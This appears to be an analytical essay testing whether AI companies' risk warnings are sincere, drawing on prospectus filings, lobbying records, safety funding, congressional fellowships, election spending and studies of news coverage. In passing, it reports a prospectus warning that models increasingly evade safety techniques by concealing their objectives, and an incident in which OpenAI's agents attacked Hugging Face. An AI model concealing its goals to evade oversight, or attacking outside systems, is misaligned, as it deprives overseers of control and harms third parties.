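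Other outsiders reject the warnings. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a briefing at which Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Institute for Research in Artificial Intelligence, said the warnings involved marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Senén Barro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent, but he was worried about cybersecurity. He also said academic research had fallen behind the frontier for lack of public investment. The experts with the fewest ties to the companies may therefore know the least about the newest models, and they have their own reason to seek funding.

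As for stupidity, Baker's complaint suggests that the warnings do the industry some harm. But companies sometimes adopt stupid plans, and a warning can boost sales without any plan. Alexander's argument is a good one against the idea of a conspiracy, but it barely addresses Serazio's claim about effects. On the left, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) concludes more modestly that companies do exaggerate but the dangers are real anyway.

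### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a first public sale of shares. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

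The law gives companies a reason to include these warnings, even though they look like damaging admissions. Shareholders can sue over an important risk that a prospectus leaves out, but they have little reason to sue over one that never materialises. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so a lawyer would have insisted on mentioning it even if everyone else at the company thought it was nonsense. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until its officers and directors had to sign a filing about it. That is partly right, because signing discourages them from leaving out a risk, though not from overstating one.

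The length of the warnings is also poor evidence. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28 percent, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, though few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction.

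Since companies have a legal incentive to sound alarmed in these filings, the calmer passages are more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the alignment of its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played the danger down compared with its other public statements. This counts against the accusation that its warnings are advertising, because investors are the people whom claims of world-ending power should impress most.

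Anthropic told some of that story in its prospectus. In a letter to investors, its founders wrote that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good. That is very close to the sales pitch Serazio describes. But Serazio's own study of more than 70 AI commercials found ordinary selling points, such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Mentioning a little danger seems to help companies with investors, but not much with customers.

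### Which bills the companies supported

Backing a law is a costly signal only if the law would cost the company something and has a chance of passing. If a rule would cost a company $1 billion a year but has a 1 percent chance of passing, its expected cost is $10 million a year. A climate reporter at The New Republic compares Amodei's proposals to oil companies' endorsement of a global carbon tax when there was no practical way to introduce one. The reporter adds that the comparison has limits, since oil companies backed efforts to play down climate change, while Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have been among the most outspoken about the dangers of AI.

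In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes all three as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These are real laws, but they placed fairly little extra burden on Anthropic because it already published much of this material.

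SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have cost companies more. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them. Anthropic asked legislators not to let the state act before harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In June 2026, Amodei asked for a similar power at the federal level, which would let the government block a model's release before it did any harm.

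Anthropic was therefore most supportive of light rules that could pass and heavy rules that had little immediate prospect of passing, and least supportive of a heavy rule that might have passed, which looks bad for the company. Amodei says that in 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a rigid list of requirements could direct 95 percent of the effort to things that hardly matter. He says the evidence changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which exposed serious risks to cybersecurity. His call for binding rules came two months after Mythos, which fits his explanation. Anthropic's response to a heavy federal bill that was close to passing would be a better test.

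OpenAI's record better fits the explanation that companies' warnings commit them to little. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. That position is coherent, but it let the company favour regulation in general while resisting the bill most likely to bind it.

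These proposals also bear on whether Anthropic wants to shut out rivals. A $10 million safety test would cost a firm with $50 million in annual revenue 20 percent of that revenue. It would cost Anthropic 0.015 percent of its revenue, which Kahn put at an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. Miller is right that fixed costs favour large firms. But Amodei, replying to Baker in a post on X, wrote that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He has also repeatedly called for smaller firms to be spared, according to Lawfare. Miller's main example, a ten-person start-up, would almost certainly fall below such thresholds, so it does not support his argument.

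Anthropic would still have an advantage over medium-sized rivals. The same test would cost a firm with $500 million in revenue 2 percent of that revenue, about 130 times Anthropic's share. Developers who publish their models' weights would also have a harder time, because they can't withdraw a model that later fails a test. Export controls fit Miller's accusation best, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But a power to block new releases would heavily affect whichever company has the most advanced models, which in 2026 was often Anthropic.

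The evidence for the distraction accusation is mixed. In the June essay, Amodei writes at length about job losses, government surveillance and electricity prices, and proposes wage insurance and a ban on bulk purchases of personal data, which a company trying to hide present harms would be unlikely to do. But the mandatory tests he wants cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and he would limit the power to block a model to those four risks. The tests would not cover a chatbot that helps a disturbed person plan a shooting. Marx is wrong that the companies talk only about the distant future, but right that their toughest proposals leave out some of the harms that have already happened. Only experiments on readers can show whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about those harms.

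### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two would account for most of the slowdown, and they depend on its rivals and on governments.

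Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts for the sake of argument that Anthropic's concern is genuine, but points out that the company was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposed slowdown, which makes it look less like an attack on Anthropic's largest rivals, though it could also protect all the leading companies from newcomers. A leading company would ask for a joint slowdown whether its concern was sincere or calculated, so the request is weak evidence of its motives.

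A unilateral slowdown would be much stronger evidence, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic doesn't intend one. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month earlier, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can honestly want a limit on everyone while refusing to stop alone, but investors and voters are getting rather different impressions of Anthropic's plans.

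The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks such positions are indefensible. In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop development at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe them should stop issuing them. This leaves out a third belief, that a careful company lowers the risk by taking part. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent if it quits and 18 percent if it stays has a reason to stay. Amodei holds roughly this view, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The belief is also very convenient for Anthropic's shareholders, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company.

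A company that delays its own work gives better evidence that it is worried about danger than one that only calls for a slowdown. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. The pause set OpenAI back against its competitors. But the attack had also embarrassed the company publicly and given regulators and lawyers good reason to look closely at it, so OpenAI may have had motives other than concern about safety.

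### Do others reassure because it pays?

Similar accusations can be made against people who play down the danger. Reassurance can help sell a product to nervous customers, draw attention away from failures, and prevent costly rules. Baker invests in technology and wants Amodei to present a more positive image of AI. Sacks warns that a regulator would make models wait for approval and put America at a disadvantage against China. A venture investor would have reason to say this whether or not the models were dangerous, just as Amodei would have reason to warn.

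Early statements are weaker evidence of sincerity for the reassuring side than for Amodei. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among senior AI researchers, ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 and now runs a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. His consistency over the years suggests that he is sincere, but he made most of his public dismissals of AI risk after he joined the industry. Nobody seems to have given up millions in equity to tell the public that AI is safe either, though the opportunity rarely arises because employees who are content with their company's work have no reason to resign.

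A company that calls the danger of an AI catastrophe negligible could show that it means it by accepting liability for one. If it puts the yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe at one in a million, accepting full liability has an expected cost of only $100,000 a year. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz both opposed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. They had other objections, including the bill's vague duties and its effect on openly published models, so their opposition doesn't prove that they privately feared a disaster. But a company could accept liability for catastrophe without also accepting the bill's audits and paperwork.

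## Tracing money: do funders shape the message?

Many people who describe AI risk in public have no AI to sell. They are researchers, congressional aides and campaigners, and someone else pays them. Critics often treat the payment as an explanation of the message. But money can affect a debate in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

- Money can change what people say. To detect this, a researcher compares the same people's views before and after they receive it.
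- Money can select people who already hold a view. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection": a company funds scientists whose views suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. Everyone involved can be sincere. The evidence would be a difference between funded and rejected applicants before any money arrives.
- Money can decide which views people hear. Coca-Cola, for example, funds genuine research on inactivity as a cause of obesity, which draws attention away from sugar. The test is whether funded work reaches more people than equally good unfunded work.

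### How medicine measures a funding effect

A funding effect is a systematic difference in research conclusions depending on who paid for the work. The best measurements come from medicine. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

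The main measure is the risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
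| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 percent of independent studies favour a drug, 67 percent of sponsored studies do. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion in either direction.

Sponsored studies did no worse than others on standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which hides from participants who is getting the real treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed the difference. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. The difference in the last row is harder to explain innocently, because that row compares each study's conclusions with its own results.

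Animal research on statins, a class of heart drugs, shows why results and conclusions need separate codes. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in independent studies than in industry-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, that gap could just about be due to chance.

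The apparent size of a funding effect also depends on the statistic used. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The published odds ratio of 2.9 is easy to misread as "three times as likely", but the ratio of the two percentages is only 1.15.

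### Why AI risk is harder to study

These comparisons work because researchers declare the funding for most trials, and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to pool. Few studies of AI risk are comparable in this way. The research includes tests of whether a model can break into a network, surveys of researchers' probability estimates, and philosophical arguments, with no common outcome like survival or blood pressure. It is also unclear what a "favourable" conclusion would be, since an AI company can gain from alarm as well as from calm.

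The size of the effect also varies by field, so the medical ratios may not hold for AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a nutrition review in which studies with full industry funding were seven times more likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

Influence can also enter through choices that look technical. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Meta study that counted a benefit to well-being as real if its p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce the result, was below 0.1. Research with outside academics on the 2020 election used stricter rules. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect, though the result would have counted under the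 looser rule. This doesn't prove that Meta bent the rules, because the correction is good practice and different teams can have different habits. But two defensible choices can make a product look better than one consistent rule would.

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares conclusions about AI risk according to who paid for them. The nearest ones measure something else:

- Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12 percent of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 reached high citation rates, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent with none. That is evidence about which work gets heard, though companies may also fund stronger teams and give them more computing power.
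- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Those least familiar with safety research were the least worried. But people often become safety researchers because they are worried, so the comparison can't show whether the job changed their views.
- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recorded an audience's opinions before and after an event at Harvard. Before it began, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50 percent. AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent.

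The Harvard survey illustrates how strong selection can be, although it did not concern grants. Anyone who surveyed the audience only afterward might have credited the speakers with a tenfold difference that already existed when people arrived.

### Safety philanthropy

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its grants include $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which produced one of the estimates of China's lag.

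The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists nine funders' expected 2026 spending, which totals about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another.

A funder of that size can shape the message without telling anyone what to write, because it largely decides which organisations exist. Coefficient Giving openly tries to start new ones, and says it is in a hurry partly because it believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If its staff prefer applicants who share that belief, their choices will make the field sound more worried. Investors can influence what AI companies say in the same way, through the founders they choose to back.

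It is less obvious which message would serve the donors' financial interests. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and another big donor, Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth invested in AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million in 2026 according to the bulletin, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a possible $40 billion a year in funding depends on two share listings.

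Researchers who persuaded governments to halt AI development would reduce their own funders' wealth. If this funding influences what they say, it could make them less critical of AI companies as easily as it could make them alarmist.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. The three senators who worked most closely on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind companies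 now.

The law allows such arrangements and the funder's own website lists the money, though Lazzaro describes the influence as covert. Open Philanthropy recorded $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows. It started the programme and then helped launch it as a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* compiles tax filings that show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 percent.

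Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Fellows and their host offices agree on the work, which has included auditing AI tools for equity. That example concerns a present harm, but Zwetsloot chose it himself. His answer also deals mainly with whether anyone instructs the fellows. Even without instructions, a programme can change what Congress hears if most of its applicants worry about the same things.

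Other interests use the same method. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays a later Politico report, which found that Microsoft and Google were among the companies supporting a science association whose researchers help Congress with AI rules. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a main backer of a scheme that placed at least 24 fellows in government. Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) found that Moskovitz was among the donors behind several new policy groups, some of which wanted limits on advanced models.

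None of these reports shows that an office changed its position because of a fellow. To test for this, a researcher could code offices' bills and hearing questions from before and after a fellow arrived, and compare them with those of offices that asked for a fellow but did not get one. Comparing them with the rest of Congress would exaggerate the fellow's effect, because offices that ask for an AI fellow already care about AI.

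### Money in the 2026 midterms

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors, wants lighter regulation than its rival, Public First. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The AI industry therefore funded both sides of the argument over regulation rather than a single shared interest.

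The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York Democratic primary. The networks pulled back as public anger grew over data centers and jobs. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts total spending by cryptocurrency and AI committees at $250 million, with $170 million from crypto and about $80 million from AI.

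Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. Public First, which opposes the industry in that fight, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", an interpretation that serves its own side. Candidates lose for many reasons, and the AI groups had mostly avoided close races.

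Win rates are also a poor measure of influence. Fairshake, the crypto committee that the AI groups copied, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Most of its wins therefore came from backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Similarly, if a committee supports candidates who already oppose regulation, their later speeches against it are not evidence that the money influenced them.

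### Lists of links

Defence funding is a good test of whether a finding can be explained by who paid for it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which the Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative and Open Philanthropy both helped fund. Of those surveyed, 68 percent wanted AI safety to have higher priority, which suited Open Philanthropy. But other results did not suit the Pentagon. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in its military at 0.73 out of 3, about half the public's rating, and 58 percent of all respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. A critic could still make the survey look biased by mentioning only Open Philanthropy's funding.

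The size of a defence research budget would also reveal little about whether funders shape the message, because such budgets pay for building AI as well as for studying its dangers. The questions a programme invites and the proposals it turns down would be more informative.

Funding links are also too common to prove much. Suppose one philanthropy funds 60 percent of the experts in a field (an invented figure). A panel of five chosen at random would include at least one grantee 99 percent of the time, so a chart of the panel's connections would almost always look damning, whatever the panel concluded.

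*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this kind of argument against the industry. It looks at an article that called for more evidence before strict regulation, and that didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. The paper calls this a red flag. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the ties don't refute the article's argument. The same reasoning applies to Politico's list of fellows.

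Disclosure also has limits. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, names Coefficient Giving as its funder and states that the funder had no role in the design or reporting. If so, Coefficient Giving did not interfere directly, but it could still have influenced the message by choosing which research to fund.

### A study that could find an effect

The best comparison group is people who applied for the same grants and narrowly missed out, since they resemble the winners more than a random sample of scientists does. The researcher asks all applicants the same question before the grant decisions and again two years later, such as how likely AI is to cause a specified disaster by 2035. In an invented example, the winners' average estimate rises from 30 to 34 percent and the others' from 12 to 14 percent.

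The final gap is 20 points, but 18 of those were there at the start, so they reflect whom the funder chose. The other 2 points are the estimated effect of the grant. Someone who surveyed only at the end might attribute all 20 points to the money.

People may adjust their answers if they think a funder will see them, so the study should also examine what they publish. Coders would read the papers with names, funders and acknowledgements removed, and record the results separately from the conclusions. Detecting a gap as large as Cochrane's, such as 50 percent versus 67 percent, would take about 130 papers in each group at the usual statistical standards. Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, but many won't lead to a paper with a conclusion about risk. The study would therefore need several years of grants or several funders.

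To measure who gets heard, the researcher would also need other experts to rate each paper's quality without seeing who funded it, and would then count citations, press mentions and invitations to testify. Industry grants should be studied the same way, with the same question and coders. The funders would have to hand over their lists of rejected applicants, and someone else would have to pay for the study.

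## Comparing press coverage with the evidence

Donors can influence which experts get heard, but most people hear those experts through journalists. To test whether news coverage follows the evidence, researchers can measure the share of coverage each kind of risk gets and compare it with recorded incidents and experts' priorities. The shares needn't match, but a large gap needs an explanation.

### What to compare the coverage with

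*Regulating AI* (2026) makes a simple version of this comparison for reports by AI committees in American states. For each risk, it compares the percentage of committee reports that mention the risk with the percentage of sources that do in the AI risk repository, a catalogue drawn from expert literature. The same calculation works for newspapers. But experts can overlook risks too. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that technical researchers and leading AI companies concentrate on discrimination, harmful content, misuse and misinformation, and neglect addiction and the loss of skills. A newspaper that wrote a lot about addiction would differ from the experts but might still be right.

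Most AI incident records come from the news, so comparing press coverage with them is partly circular, because a harm that no reporter noticed is missing from both. The OECD's *AIM* monitor listed about 18,935 AI incidents and hazards in November 2026, all of which software had found in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, these are probably only a subset of the total, and the organisation plans to add court rulings.

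Hand-compiled lists also depend on where the compilers look. In a roundup, an editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) describes noticing manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and then searching the local press for earlier cases. Anyone who counted incidents by country would see a cluster in Kosovo that came partly from this search.

Counting alarming words in articles doesn't work well either. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes an article in which "threat" referred to government action against universities and AI came up only in passing. Someone has to check whether each article connects AI to the harm.

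### Rare catastrophes leave no record

Past incidents are a poor guide to how much coverage a possible catastrophe deserves. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI accidents kill 100 people a year, one at a time, and that there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million. The disaster accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the accidents. But there is a 99 percent chance that ten years will pass with about 1,000 accidents and no disaster, in which case a newspaper that divided its space by past incidents would not cover the larger danger at all.

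*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Replying to a *Nature* editorial from the same year, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today, the paper argues for caring about both. The principle is sound, but it doesn't set a threshold. Informed estimates of the chance of extinction range from near zero to about 80 percent, so nobody can use them to calculate the right share of press coverage.

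### What newspapers cover

The widest content study is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 outlets in 27 countries. These were about a quarter of the articles the researchers wanted, since many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that described at least one harm and sorted the harms into categories.

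| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, abusive speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

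The 7.2 percent is a share of articles that report harm. The share of all the AI articles the researchers obtained is 2.8 percent, even though the period includes the open letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. The claim that extinction crowds everything else out of the news therefore looks wrong, at least for this sample.

Whether 7 percent is too much or too little depends on what it is compared with. No AI system has caused an extinction, so any coverage of that risk is high relative to past incidents. But it is rather low relative to researchers' concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

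Two researchers agreed almost perfectly when labeling a sample of 1,060 harms, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs much less well, with an average F1 score of 0.60. (F1 combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its finds that are correct; a perfect score is 1.) The researchers dropped six categories that the model handled badly, so the ranking leaves out ordinary failures of performance and safety. Errors on this scale are unlikely to reverse a gap between 51 and 7 percent, but they could easily reverse one between 7 and 8 percent.

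*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a smaller study by the same team, is better. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. GPT-4o labeled them using the seven categories of the AI risk repository, with an F1 score of 0.90. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. Israel and South Africa had the highest shares for discrimination and toxic content, and the researchers tentatively link this to the two countries' histories and conflicts. Journalists in all six countries could read the same research on AI, so local concerns must explain much of the variation.

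*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses matching categories, which allows a rough comparison. Malicious use makes up a somewhat smaller share of risk mentions in the American articles than of incidents in RiskNet. It appears in 31.1 percent of the articles, but an article can mention several risks, and five of the seven categories alone add up to 128 percent. Dividing 31.1 by 128 puts malicious use at 24 percent of mentions at most, while cyberattacks, weapons and fraud together make up 29.9 percent of RiskNet's incidents. Part of the difference may come from job losses, which many articles discuss but which can seldom be logged as a single incident.

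### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues also compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using an independent website's ratings of political bias.

| Kind of risk | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

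The third row is surprising until one reads the articles. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both sets of articles count as discrimination, so the shares don't show the sharpest disagreement, which is over who the victims are.

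Similarly, when covering system failures, left-biased outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products, while right-biased ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in right-biased outlets (9.1 percent of articles) than in left-biased ones (6.8 percent). Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-biased outlets. Both samples also end before Trump returned to office and his officials began to disparage AI safety, so the pattern may have changed since.

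### Whose voices appear

Journalists often depend on the people who make the technology. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Rasmus Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford, cites a 2018 study of British news. Nearly 60 percent of the articles studied centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry provided 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

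In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) measured how the tone of articles about AI relates to the people they quote. Their coders read 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, and recorded whether each stressed benefits or costs. They also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product being discussed, and counted university researchers who had built the product as having a stake.

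| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's subject may determine both whether it quotes developers and whether it is positive. A reporter who covers the launch of a useful product will naturally call its maker and describe what it does, while one who covers a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. To test whether quoting developers itself makes an article more positive, a researcher would need to compare several articles about the same product that quote different sources.

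The study period ended months before ChatGPT's release, and the coverage reflects this. Over half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only five mentioned massive job losses. A study of the same newspapers today would probably find something quite different.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined who supplied the frames in one quality paper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, from November 2020 to November 2022. In 1,588 articles, journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the frames, business figures 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Excluding journalists, business figures supplied more than a third of the remaining frames and politicians less than a tenth.

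Zai and colleagues repeated the analysis with software, which put politicians first at 32.8 percent and journalists at only 14.6 percent. The software counted anyone who was the grammatical subject of a sentence as a voice, including ministers whom reporters had only written about. A researcher using only the software would have concluded that politicians led the debate.

### Newsroom habits or political motives?

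Editors may choose a frame because it helps a party or a policy, but they also have ordinary reasons to favour some stories. Companies are easy to reach and constantly announce things, conflict makes a good story, and fear attracts readers. An owner may also have investments to protect. These explanations predict different patterns of coverage, so the content studies provide a little evidence about each.

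If convenient sources shape the news, the tone of coverage should vary with who is quoted. The figures from Vicsek and colleagues are consistent with this, though the reservation about subjects still applies.

The evidence on whether editors favor frightening stories is mixed. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the journalist Matthew Hutson, who thinks people are "naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news". It also cites an analysis that found British headlines from early 2023 were often sensational. But in the 27-country study, only one AI article in 36 mentioned extinction, which is fewer than we would expect if editors simply printed whatever was most frightening. That study measured articles rather than headlines, which may be scarier.

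The *Washington Post* provides a small test of whether owners influence coverage. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which sells AI services. Yet it was the most critical of the three American papers in 2021 and 2022, with half of its articles stressing costs, compared with 27 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*. Evidence from one paper over such a short period can't rule out an owner's influence elsewhere.

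A political motive would produce the differences between left- and right-leaning outlets, but so would an apolitical editor's knowledge of what readers like. Some of the reports were also true, which gives any editor a reason to run them. The six-country study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't compare how outlets covered the same event or account for whom they quoted.

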